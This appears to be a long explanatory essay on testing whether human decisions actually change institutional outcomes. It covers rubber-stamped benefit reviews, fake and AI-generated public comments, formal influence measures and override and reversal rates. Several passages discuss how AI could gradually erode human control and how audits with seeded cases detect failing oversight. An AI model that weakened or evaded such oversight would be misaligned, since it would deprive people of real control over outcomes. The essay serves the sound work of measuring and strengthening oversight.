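# Testing whether human decisions change what institutions do

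## What formal records of human control leave out

Human oversight means arrangements that let people steer what an institution does. These people may be officials who must approve a decision before it takes effect, voters, or members of the public who write to a regulator about a proposed rule. Institutions usually cite formal records as proof that these arrangements work, such as signatures, log entries, or counts of comments or votes. These records are evidence that a person took part, but they don't show whether taking part changed anything. Researchers in several fields have found ways to measure this by changing a human decision, or the case a human must decide, and observing whether the outcome changes too. Such tests have become more pressing as software takes over the work that leads up to a decision, because the human's part can shrink to a click while the record stays the same.

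### A signed refusal

Suppose software reads an application for a disability benefit, scores it and recommends refusal. An official opens the file, looks at the recommendation and signs. The agency's log records the official's name and the time, and the claimant gets a refusal letter. If she complains that a machine turned her down, the agency can point to the log.

Suppose an official has two hundred claims to clear in a day and signs whatever recommendation appears on the screen. If the screen recommended a refusal, the official would sign it even if the file held a specialist's report that plainly entitled the claimant to the money. This is a failure of the *review step*, the step from the facts of a case to the human's decision. The review step works if different facts would have led to a different decision.

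Suppose the official reads every page, thinks the recommendation is wrong and declines to sign. The agency's software then sends the unsigned file to a colleague, who signs it, or the payment system acts on the score once a deadline passes. The official's judgment was good, but the claimant still gets nothing. The failure is in the *execution step*, which runs from the human's decision to what the institution does. This step works if a different decision would have led to a different outcome.

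An auditor who later opens the file finds a signature under the refusal whether the reviewer never read the case, objected without effect, or read it carefully, had the power to stop the refusal, and agreed with the software. The signature therefore doesn't show whether the reviewer had any control. Control requires both noticing errors and being able to change the outcome. A reviewer who spots every error but whose objections are ignored has no more control over the outcome than one who never opens the file.

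The auditor cannot establish that officials' decisions determine payments by collecting more files of the same kind. Say he compares a thousand decisions with what the agency then paid, and finds that they match in 990 cases. The payments may follow the decisions, or the payments and the decisions may both follow the score. Either arrangement would produce the same correlation, however many files he compared.

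An *intervention* would show whether the officials' decisions affect payments. It is a change made from outside to one factor, usually at random, so that any later difference in the outcome must come from that factor. The auditor could draw some files by lottery, have the official reverse the decision in those files only, and see whether the payments reverse too, with a safeguard so that no claimant loses money. The lottery is unrelated to the score, the claimant's health or anything else in the file, so if payments in the drawn files differ from the rest by more than chance would explain, the officials' decisions caused the difference. To test the review step, the auditor would change the file and see whether the official's decision changes. A person's *influence* is the probability that the outcome changes when their decision changes and all else stays fixed.

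### What the rules ask for

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard on which every legal regime relies. Its examples are the right to human intervention in Article 22 of the EU's data-protection regulation, the oversight duty in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, and the handling of exceptions in the Indian judgment on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity system. It warns that having a person approve each decision, the strongest form of control on its list, becomes rubber-stamping as the number of cases grows. The paper also sets two conditions for "meaningful" control. *Tracking* means that the system's behaviour responds to the human's reasons, and *tracing* means that the behaviour can be followed back to a human who understood it and could influence it. Tracking requires both the review step and the execution step. A signature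 provides only part of tracing, because it names a person without showing that they understood the behaviour or could influence it.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports the more detailed view that an overseer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The execution step needs causal power, and the review step needs epistemic access, meaning that the overseer can find out what is going on in the case. The benefit example left out self-control and fitting intentions. Without them, a reviewer may see the error and have the power to stop it, but still let it through because she is tired or because objecting would hurt her career.

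Several writers in 2026 complained that human presence is being treated as human control. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that US states such as Maryland, Kentucky, Texas and Montana are writing frameworks for public-sector AI based on inventories, impact assessments and required human review. He fears that policymakers will "confuse human presence with human judgment". He is partly worried about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when available information shows it is wrong. In his own research, using tools that gave direct answers was associated with growing reliance, and people who had come to rely on them then missed even obvious errors. An agency that introduces such a tool may therefore weaken its human review over time without any change in its procedures or logs.

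Proposed remedies differ in how far they move beyond records. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system, whereas many now require only that a reviewer be present. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls the problem "fictional human oversight" and asks organisations to replace nominal claims with "explicit tests of reviewing power". Its practical recommendations, however, are mostly good conditions for review: a minimum budget of review time, access to the primary evidence, measurable routes for overriding and escalating, a named person responsible for safety, and fixed criteria for stopping or rolling back a system. These would probably help, but an institution can document a time budget and a named person as easily as a signature, and only the override routes and stopping criteria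 come close to something an outsider could test. Spatola's advice to check whether users can still detect a system's failures after long exposure to it is closer to an intervention, since someone has to introduce the failures.

### Counting the public

Public participation also leaves formal records, and the best-documented case of such records being inflated comes from telecoms. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) considered repealing its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery. Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains that federal agencies must consider public comments when they write rules. The proposed repeal drew more than 22 million comments, a record. Four years later, an investigation by the New York Attorney General,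 Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of them, about four in five, were fake, according to Arbel (2021) of the Associated Press.

Most of the fake comments came from two sources. A campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for some 8.5 million. According to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*, a single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million more. NYSSCPA's *NY AG James Says Broadband Industry Flooded FCC with Fake Comments* (2021), a notice from New York's society of accountants that draws on press coverage, reports that Broadband for America, the group behind the industry campaign, spent $4.2 million, which works out to roughly 49 cents a comment.

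Fake comments can enter the record without anyone at the top ordering a forgery. Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021) notes that investigators found fakes on both sides of the issue and no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. The comments came from "lead generators", firms that collect people's details for marketing. Three of these firms agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties and disgorgement, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. A client who buys comments by the million receives a count that doesn't show whether real people are behind them.

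*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, calls the alarm over fake comments overwrought and blames a misconception of how this kind of rulemaking works. This is partly right, because the agency has to weigh the arguments and facts that people send in, and a million copies of one argument are still one argument. But the 22 million comments are evidence of public influence over the rule only if the agency gives weight to numbers, in which case influence could be bought for 49 cents a comment. The FCC's chairman at the time, Ajit Pai, favoured repeal, and the repeal went through. The docket would look the same whether or not any of the comments, real or fake, had affected that decision.

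According to a post on the blog Schneier on Security (2021), the 2017 scheme came to light because it was relatively crude. The post warned that AI was making it possible to produce genuine-seeming comments in bulk. A case from Southern California shows how much harder it may already be to tell whether comments are genuine. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates the air of more than 17 million people, voted on rules to shift homes away from gas heating. The rules would have put fees on new gas furnaces (starting at $100) and gas water heaters (starting at $50) and set sales targets for electric ones. The board's agenda items usually attract a handful of comments, but this one attracted more than 20,000 in opposition, and the board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

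The Los Angeles Times later found through public records that the emails had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Its investigation also ran in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Despite that headline, the article says it is unclear how AI was used in this campaign. CiviClick's website offers AI help with composing custom letters, which are harder to spot than copies of a form letter, but the company did not answer the reporters' questions. The district's staff wrote to a small sample of the supposed senders. Of the five who replied, two had sent their message and three knew nothing about it. Five replies are far too few to support an estimate for 20,000 emails, and the district drew no firm conclusion. In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and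 four district attorneys to investigate this and a second alleged campaign, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, an environmental group, had backed the rules. In the Government Technology article, Sierra Club official Dylan Plummer pointed to a North Carolina campaign that used CiviClick emails to support a gas pipeline expansion, and to a San Francisco Bay Area campaign that sent letters on air district rules through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI.

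The fact that the board received 20,000 emails and then voted no doesn't show that the emails changed the outcome. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly swayed the board, and a shift of two votes would have passed the rules. But other pressures also favored a no vote. Two years earlier, a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. In the weeks before the vote, the region's US Attorney had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, according to Matt Klink, the consultant who took credit for the email campaign, and many residents who joined the meeting objected to the cost. Klink and the defeated side also have business and political reasons, respectively, to believe the emails worked. To learn what the emails did, someone would have had to vary them, for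 instance by delivering them only to board members chosen by lottery.

### The proposal to measure effects

The idea of monitoring human influence over years comes largely from work on how AI may affect human control of society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose that control without any sudden takeover. As AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state, it could weaken voting, consumer choice and other means by which people steer these systems. Elections might still take place and legislatures still sit, with every formal record in order, while how people voted mattered less and less.

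In their section on estimating disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues therefore include the "effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes" among their indicators. Neither turnout nor the number of consultations would capture this. They also admit that external reference points are lacking. If a whole society drifts, there is no unchanged society to compare it with. An intervention partly addresses this problem because the cases that the lottery left alone serve as a comparison. Repeating the benefit experiment every few years in the same agency could show whether officials' influence is rising or falling. It could not show how much influence officials ought to have, or what happens in the parts of an institution where nobody experiments.

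A post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, makes a more modest proposal. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that many existing measures count how widely people use AI, which does not separate uses that give people more control from uses that take it away. If everyone has AI write their code, for example, they may be no less in charge than before. The post suggests looking at whether people can predict what a system will do, whether they report feeling disempowered, and whether they are rubber-stamping its decisions. To test for rubber-stamping, it proposes sending overseers examples that they should flag and checking whether they do. Some regulators now give similar advice. The post also illustrates power without understanding by imagining a person who receives a remote control for the universe with no explanation of the buttons. Her choices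 are executed flawlessly, but she has no way to review them.

A commenter with a paper on the subject at a 2026 AI conference replied to the post that the test is a good idea and would probably catch many failures, but that it leaves out the institution. Testers will tend to plant errors that are easy to define and that everybody expects. More seriously, oversight can fail even when the overseer does everything right, because the organisation fears the legal liability of acting on the warning or acts too slowly. In the benefit office, planted files would show whether officials notice a wrong refusal, but not whether the claimant then gets her money. An agency with alert reviewers would get full marks even if its payment system never carried out their corrections. The objection seems right, and the remedy is a second experiment that follows the official's decision through to the payment.

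All of this assumes that the measurements would stay accurate once institutions knew about them. Comment counts were presumably a fair guide to public interest until someone had a reason to inflate them, and a test of influence could become unreliable in the same way. An agency that recognised the planted files could read those carefully and rubber-stamp the rest. But an effect may be harder to fake than a record. A signature takes a second and a comment cost 49 cents, whereas faking an effect means making real outcomes follow human decisions whenever somebody might be measuring.

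## How influence is defined and measured by changing a decision

Political scientists were trying to measure influence by its effects long before software took part in official decisions. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl of Yale University defined A's power over B as the extent to which A can make B act differently than B otherwise would. In Dahl's example, a man on a street corner orders all drivers to keep to the right, which they would have done anyway. A police officer at an intersection where most cars go straight orders drivers to turn, and they do. Drivers obey both orders, but only the officer has power over them, because only the officer's order changes what they do.

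Dahl turned this idea into a number, M (for *Macht*, the German for power). M is the probability that B takes an action if A intervenes, minus the probability that B takes it if A does nothing. Suppose a student has a 1% chance of reading a book over the holidays. If his professor recommends it and the chance stays at 1%, M is 0. If the professor threatens to fail him and the chance rises to 99%, M is 0.98.

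Influence is hard to measure because measuring it requires knowing what would have happened if the decision had been different. Dahl and two colleagues ranked 34 US senators by comparing how often the Senate passed a measure when a given senator voted for it and when he voted against it. Dahl noted that a senator who guessed which side would win and always voted with it would top this ranking without influencing anyone. He called this the problem of the chameleon. An official whose decisions match the agency's payments in 990 cases out of 1,000 may be a chameleon too. Dahl proposed observing what senators did before each vote, but he doubted that such data would often exist. An auditor who reverses decisions by lottery doesn't need such data, because a chameleon cannot predict the lottery's result.

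Dahl avoided equating power with causation because philosophers had no agreed account of causation. The philosopher James Woodward later developed an interventionist account that suits the purpose, in which one factor causes another if an intervention on the first would change the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008) describes such theories as treating causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects", and notes that they are popular among social scientists and statisticians. The intervention must override whatever normally determines the first factor and must not affect the outcome except through that factor. An auditor who phones the payments team to say he has reversed a decision breaks the second condition, because the team may react to the call.

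A later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses the objection that such theories are circular because an intervention is itself a cause. This objection matters less to an auditor than to someone who hopes to explain causation in non-causal terms, because the auditor only needs to accept that a lottery can determine which decisions he reverses.

### The probability that one decision matters

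Mathematicians who study voting rules define influence more exactly. They treat an institution as a function *f* that takes a list of yes-or-no decisions, *x*, and returns a yes-or-no outcome. O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, calls decision *i* pivotal if flipping it, while leaving all the others alone, changes the outcome. The influence of decision *i* is the probability that it is pivotal:

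Inf*ᵢ*(*f*) = Pr[*f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x* with decision *i* flipped)]

In a simple majority vote among 101 people, one person's vote is pivotal only if the other 100 split evenly. If everyone votes by tossing a fair coin, the probability of an even split is the number of ways to choose 50 people out of 100, divided by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 0.08. This probability, the voter's influence, is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of voters, so one voter among 10,001 has an influence of about 0.008.

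When votes are modelled as coin tosses, this measure is the Banzhaf index, which scholars have long used to judge whether voting systems are fair. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, trace it to papers by Banzhaf in 1965 and Penrose in 1946. The index can identify members who have votes but no influence. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, imagine four representatives with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes, where a majority of votes wins. Any two of the three larger members can outvote everybody else, so each of the three has an influence of one half. The member with 2 votes has none, because her votes cannot change the result however the others vote.

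In an election with a million voters, the coin-toss model implies a typical margin of about a tenth of a percentage point. Most large elections are much less close, because real people don't vote by tossing coins. Using US and European election data, Gelman and colleagues found that the chance of casting a decisive vote is roughly inversely proportional to the number of voters, not to its square root as the coin-toss model predicts. If each of the 101 voters has a 60% chance of voting yes instead of 50%, the influence of one vote drops from 0.08 to about 0.01 under the same voting rule. Influence therefore depends on the cases as well as the rule, so an auditor should flip decisions in a random sample of the cases the institution actually handles.

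### Why a required signature is not enough

Suppose the benefits agency pays a claim if and only if the official signs it. Flipping her decision changes the outcome every time, so her influence is 1, the highest possible value. It is still 1 if she signs all two hundred of the day's files without opening them, because influence depends on what would happen if she refused, not on how often she refuses.

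This is how influence should work, because someone who could stop every payment has power over payments. But it means flipping decisions tests only the execution step, so the auditor also has to change the facts in some files to test the review step.

Multiplying the rates for the two steps gives the share of errors stopped. Suppose the software wrongly recommends refusing 1,000 claims. If these errors change the official's decision 20% of the time, she objects to 200 of the refusals. If the agency then carries out 90% of her decisions, 180 claimants get their money, so 18% of the errors are stopped. Another agency would also stop 18% if its officials objected to 900 of the refusals but its payment system carried out only 20% of their decisions.

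Claimants fare equally badly at both agencies, but the agencies need different fixes. At the agency where officials miss most errors, a perfect payment system would raise the share of errors stopped only from 18% to 20%, while perfect review would raise it to 90%. More training for officials would achieve almost nothing at the other agency, where the payment system doesn't carry out most of their decisions. This difference is a good reason to test each step separately, because a single figure for the whole process would not show it.

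Multiplying the rates assumes that they are independent, meaning that the agency is as likely to carry out a correction on files where officials catch errors as on files where they don't. That may be false if, for example, officials are best at spotting mistakes in large claims, which the finance department is most reluctant to pay. With rates of 20% and 90%, the true share of stopped errors could be anywhere from 10% (if every failure to carry out a decision falls on a file where the official caught the error) to 20% (if none does). The auditor can avoid the assumption by planting an error in a file and following that file through to payment, though he will still want the separate rates to find out where the process fails.

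He also needs files without errors. An official who objects to every refusal would catch all 1,000 mistakes, but she would also object to the correct refusals, and her decisions would not depend on the facts. Pairs of files that differ only in the fact that settles the claim would reveal this. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, point out that human oversight can itself introduce errors and bias, so a high rate of intervention is not by itself a good sign.

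### How many decisions to change

If an auditor flips five decisions and no outcome changes, he has learned little. When the true influence is *e*, the probability that *n* independent flips all leave the outcome unchanged is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. To reduce this probability to *d*, he needs about ln(1/*d*)/*e* flips. If *e* and *d* are both 0.05, that is about 3/0.05, or 60 flips. If 60 flips change nothing, he can be 95% confident that the influence is below 5%. Ruling out an influence of 1% or more with the same confidence would take about 300 flips.

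Sixty flips are enough to detect an influence of this size but not to measure it precisely. The auditor would need roughly 230 flips to estimate a rate near 18% to within five percentage points at the same level of confidence.

These numbers also assume that the auditor can see each case's outcome both with and without the flip. He can do this by running the same file twice through a copy of the payment software, but a real committee votes on a proposal only once. With a committee, he has to compare a group of cases in which he changed something with a group in which he didn't, and the ordinary variation between cases makes any effect harder to detect. If about half of all cases end in approval anyway, he needs nearly 1,600 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, a difference of five percentage points. A small agency may not handle that many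 in a year.

The method does not work for a single vote in a large election. Among about 20,000 contested US House elections held over a century, Gelman and colleagues found no ties. But about 500 were decided by fewer than 1,000 votes, and researchers can estimate the chance of a tie by extrapolating from such close results. To study how much the public influences policy, researchers generally use statistics to estimate the influence of whole groups instead.

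### When no single decision matters

Suppose two managers can each block a payment, and both object to the same one. If the auditor reverses either objection, the other still blocks the payment. A test that flips one decision at a time would therefore assign each manager zero influence over this payment, although together they stopped it. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*, meaning that several causes are present and each would have been sufficient alone. The South Coast air board's vote may be an example. If the threat of a federal lawsuit or the opposition of local governments would have defeated the gas-heating rules anyway, withholding the 20,000 emails would not have changed the outcome, even if the emails alone would also have been enough to defeat the rules.

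*Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) discusses a voting rule under which a country made up of tribes goes to war if every member of at least one tribe wants to. A voter is pivotal only if everyone else in her tribe wants war and no other tribe is unanimously for it. With 16 tribes of four people who each vote by coin toss, this happens just under 5% of the time. In a simple majority vote of about the same size, each voter would be pivotal twice as often.

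The mathematicians Ben-Or and Linial, who devised the tribes rule, also proposed a way round the problem. They defined the influence of a *set* of people as the probability that the set could still change the outcome once everyone outside it has decided. *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* (2021) examines this definition and includes an example that fits the benefits agency well. The function has six inputs and returns 1 only if all six are 0, like a refusal that stands only if none of six reviewers objects. If the reviewers decide by coin toss, one reviewer has an influence of only 1 in 32, because somebody else has usually objected. Three reviewers together have an influence of 1 in 8, and all six have an influence of 1.

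Treating decisions as coin tosses is again misleading for a real office. If each reviewer independently objects to only 1% of files, the other five all stay silent 95% of the time, and a single reviewer's influence is 0.95. Overdetermination causes trouble when the sufficient causes tend to occur together, such as when all the reviewers respond to the same glaring mistake. The auditor should then flip several decisions at once. He cannot try every combination, because even ten people form more than 1,000 groups, but he might start with groups whose members hold the same power, such as everyone who can block a payment.

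### Having an effect and getting one's way

A person can have a large effect and still not get what she wants. Dahl noticed that his measure, M, doesn't depend on what A intends. He imagined asking his son to stay at home on Saturday morning and mow the lawn. The boy would have stayed at home without the request, but the request makes him go swimming. Dahl called this negative power, and M is −1 if the request always has this effect.

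The two ideas separate completely under an artificial rule by which a motion passes if the number of yes votes is even. Flipping any vote changes the outcome, so every voter has an influence of 1. But a voter can't tell whether a yes vote will pass or defeat the motion unless she knows how the others voted. If everyone votes by coin toss, Dahl's M is 0 for each voter. *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* defines power instead as the ability to narrow the range of possible outcomes. The voter has no power by that definition either, since the motion may pass or fail whatever she does.

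Suppose a benefits agency's software recalculates a whole claim whenever an official corrects it, which raises some payments and cuts others in ways that she can't foresee. An auditor who recorded only whether the payment changed would conclude that she had a great deal of control. He should also record whether it changed in the direction she intended.

People can also get what they want without having any effect. In *Power and Luck*, Lukes and Haglund discuss the proposal that social scientists should call this luck and distinguish it from power. Gelman and colleagues show that if everyone votes by coin toss, a voter's power equals twice her probability of being on the winning side, minus one. A voter with no power still wins half the time, and one of 101 voters wins about 54% of the time. Outside this model, the gap between success and power can be much wider. An official who agrees with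 the software on 99% of claims will get the outcome she favours 99% of the time, even if the agency ignores all her objections. Asking officials whether they are satisfied with the results therefore can't establish that they control them.

### Coalitions, empowerment and tracking

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose formal measures of control based on which groups can determine outcomes, rather than on changing one decision at a time. Their report for the research organisation RAND, *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, uses social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. In this theory, a coalition is decisive if its members get their way whenever they all agree. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small they can be, and who belongs to the smallest ones. They also suggest monitoring how far away the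 model's end state is, in which a single minimal coalition decides everything.

For example, in a committee of five that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If software takes over two of the seats, only one of the ten coalitions is entirely human, though every coalition still includes at least one human. If software takes a third seat, it can decide the outcome without any human vote.

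Because this method counts groups, it still works when a decision is overdetermined. It can also detect a change in influence early, since the composition of the coalitions may shift before any decision turns out differently. But an analyst who reads the coalitions off the committee's rules will count three humans who copy the software's recommendation the same as three who think for themselves. Changing the facts of a case and watching their votes would distinguish them. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux also recommends watching behaviour, including how often people override AI recommendations and how much time they have to decide. He says the team is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models affect human decision-making. The RAND model includes agenda control, in which AI shapes the options that reach the human. A flip test can easily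 miss this because it only switches between the options on the list.

*Empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005 for robots and other agents, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses. It is based on channel capacity from information theory, and equals the most information, in bits, that the agent's choice of action could transmit to its later sensor readings. An official who decides a claim with an approve button and a refuse button has 1 bit of empowerment if the buttons always work and she sees the results. A third working button, which sends the claim to a specialist, raises this to about 1.6 bits. If the system reverses a random 10% of decisions, an official with two buttons has only about 0.53 bits.

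The examples above come out differently under the three measures, assuming that each person sees only the final outcome:

| Situation | Influence | Dahl's M | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official whose signature alone settles the payment | 1 | 1 | 1 bit |
| One of 101 voters, simple majority, coin-toss votes | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.005 bits |
| One voter under the even-number rule, coin-toss votes | 1 | 0 | 0 bits |
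| Person whose instructions always produce the opposite | 1 | −1 | 1 bit |

Empowerment handles the even-number rule better than influence does, because an effect nobody can predict transmits no information. The person whose instructions always backfire also gets the maximum score, which makes sense if she has noticed the pattern and can ask for the opposite of what she wants. But empowerment measures what a person could do with the available actions, whether or not she does it. The official who signs everything unread still scores 1 bit, and the owner of the unlabelled remote control for the universe would have an enormous score. Estimating empowerment also requires trying every option many times, which is easy with a simulated robot but hard in a benefits agency. Flipping decisions in a sample of real files takes less work, and the auditor can add a test of the review step.

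The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed the tracking condition of meaningful human control, which requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. Tests of the review and execution steps provide evidence of this, but an official can respond to an error without responding to the reason it matters. Suppose the auditor's planted files all lack a reference number, and the official objects to them only because of that. Her decisions would change with the planted errors, but she would miss the same errors in real files that have a reference number. The auditor could detect this by varying the reference number and the medical evidence separately.

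Tracking can also exist where no official has any influence. Software might pay every claim exactly as the law prescribes, with nobody reviewing individual files. No official makes a decision that the auditor could flip, but the system may still follow the legislature's reasons closely. To test that, the auditor would change the rule instead. For instance, he could raise the income limit in a copy of the system and check whether the newly entitled people, and only they, start to receive the benefit.

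## Override and reversal rates in systems already in use

Reversing decisions by lottery takes effort and a willing institution, but many institutions already have two figures that seem to offer easier evidence of human control. The *override rate* is the share of machine recommendations that the human reviewer decides against. The *reversal rate* is the share of challenged decisions that are overturned on appeal or later review. Both are more informative than a signature, because an override or a reversal at least shows that a person disagreed with the original recommendation or decision. Neither measures control by itself, because the override rate also depends on how often the machine is wrong, and the reversal rate also depends on who decides to appeal.

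### Two opposite reviewers with the same rate

Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong, and a reviewer overrides 200, for an override rate of 2%. A perfect reviewer would have this rate because she would override exactly the 200 wrong recommendations. A reviewer who picked 200 files at random would have the same rate, but only about 4 of her overrides would correct an error, since 2% of all recommendations are wrong. The other 196 or so would replace a correct decision with a wrong one.

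| Reviewer | Override rate | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every error | 2% | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 200 files at random | 2% | 4 | 196 | 392 |
| Signs everything | 0% | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Objects to 1,000 files, including 150 of the errors | 10% | 150 | 850 | 900 |

The random reviewer leaves almost twice as many wrong decisions as the one who approves everything. The reviewer with the highest override rate does the most damage, even though she catches three quarters of the errors. An agency that set its officials an override target could therefore make its decisions worse.

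A reviewer cannot correct more recommendations than she overrides, so the override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors she can have caught. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases and she overrides 0.5%, she has caught at most a quarter of the errors. Calculating this share requires the software's error rate, which the override log doesn't contain.

The override rate can also depend heavily on the denominator. If the software recommended refusal in only 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, and all 200 overrides turned a refusal into an approval, the reviewer overrode 2% of all recommendations but 20% of refusals. An agency could truthfully quote either figure, but neither shows whether it carried out the overrides.

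Reported rates for some public systems are low. Polish labour offices used software to sort unemployed people into groups that qualified for different kinds of help, and clerks reportedly changed its choice in under 1% of cases. Prison staff in Catalonia reportedly depart from RisCanvi, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, about 3% of the time. Both percentages are only rough guides without the number of cases and the period they cover. The same rate can also reflect very different levels of human control, depending on how often the software is wrong. Clerks who overrode 1% of the Polish software's choices would have corrected at most a tenth of its errors if it was wrong in 10% of cases, but could have corrected all of them if it was wrong in 0.5%.

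The same problem arises when an AI agent asks its user for permission before it acts. The share of requests that users approve is one minus the override rate. If most requests are for harmless actions such as opening a file, a careful user and one who has stopped reading will both approve nearly all of them. The approval rate would be more useful if the developer reported it separately for actions that could do harm.

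### When the machine may simply be good

Someone who runs such a system could reply that reviewers rarely object because the software is rarely wrong, and this may be true. If the software made only 20 errors in 10,000 cases, a perfect reviewer would override 0.2% of its decisions, and any further overrides would spoil correct ones. She could still have full influence over the outcome.

An official may rarely override a system because it is rarely wrong. To test this explanation in a given agency, an auditor could draw a random sample of accepted recommendations and have independent experts decide those cases afresh. Suppose an official overrides 50 of 10,000 recommendations, all correctly, and the experts find 9 errors in a sample of 600 that she accepted. That 1.5% error rate implies about 150 errors among the 9,950 she accepted, so she would have caught about 50 of 200 errors, or a quarter.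 With so few errors in the sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 42%, but the claim that she hardly ever had anything to correct would be false. If the experts found no errors in the 600, the auditor could be 95% confident that she had accepted fewer than about 50 wrong recommendations in total, and the explanation would look much stronger.

The experts should not see the software's recommendation, since it could sway them as it may have swayed the official. Their decisions would then also provide an estimate of *baseline disagreement*, which is how often people who have not seen the recommendation disagree with it. Researchers can measure this by withholding a score at random, as they did with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. If people working alone disagree with the software in 15% of cases, and people who see its advice override it in 2%, the advice is probably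 changing their decisions. The changes may be improvements, so the auditor still needs to know which decisions were right.

Wrong recommendations are hard to identify where the law leaves room for judgment. Two competent officials may disagree about whether a claimant is fit to work without either being mistaken. In such cases, the auditor could have several experts decide each file and count a recommendation as wrong only if nearly all of them reject it.

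An auditor can make some useful comparisons without experts. If an agency assigns files at random, each official should see about the same mix of good and bad recommendations. If one official overrides 60 of her 1,000 files and a colleague overrides none, the files are very unlikely to explain the difference, and at least one of the officials is missing errors or creating them. An auditor could also look at override rates after an update made the software worse. Attentive reviewers should have overridden more of its recommendations, so an unchanged rate would suggest that they had stopped checking.

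None of these methods works well if the software has made almost no errors, because the reviewer has had almost nothing to catch. She might notice a serious failure next year, or she might have lost the habit of looking. To find out, the agency would have to show her some errors by mixing seeded cases (test cases with known answers) into her ordinary work.

### Who appeals, and what that does to the reversal rate

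Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Its insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before it will pay for a treatment. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, an analysis by the health-policy research organisation KFF, counts 4.1 million denials that year, or 7.7% of requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and the insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7% of those appealed.

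The published reversal rate of 80.7% covers only denials that were appealed, so it does not show that four out of five denials were mistakes. About 470,000 of the 4.1 million denials (11.5%) were appealed, and the insurers granted about 380,000 of those appeals, or roughly 9% of all denials. Nobody knows how many of the other 3.6 million would have been overturned on appeal. The share of all denials that could not survive an appeal could therefore be anywhere from 9%, if insurers would have upheld all the rest, to 98%, if they would have overturned them all.

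The rate for all denials would be close to 80.7% only if the appealed cases were typical, and they probably weren't. Doctors are more likely to appeal a denial they think is plainly mistaken, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But the patients with the strongest claim to care may be too ill to appeal, which would lower the reversal rate. A reversal also doesn't always mean that the first decision was careless, because the appeal may have included a scan or a letter that the first reviewer never saw.

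The figures are fairly good evidence that patients who appealed influenced insurers' decisions. A denial normally stands unless somebody challenges it, so a challenge probably changed at least part of the outcome in about 380,000 cases. But the figures provide little evidence of whether anyone at the insurer reviewed the first decision properly, and the large majority of patients, who never appealed, did not benefit from this influence.

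Figures on admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients often recover after a hospital stay, complicate the idea that only the strongest cases reach appeal. In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), which examined requests for these admissions. According to *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% of Appealed SNF Admission* (2026), a summary by PALTmed, an association of long-term care clinicians, the data covered June 2024 and came from 19 parent companies with about 86% of Medicare Advantage enrolment. The companies denied 12% of requests, with rates ranging from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of the appealed denials.

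If people appealed only the most obvious mistakes, a higher appeal rate should come with a lower reversal rate. For nursing-home denials, both rates are higher than for Medicare Advantage as a whole. This doesn't prove that selection is weak, since nursing-home denials may be worse than other denials. But the inspector general was right to treat the result as a reason to examine the initial decisions. Even if every unappealed denial was correct, the insurers later reversed about 17% of all of these denials.

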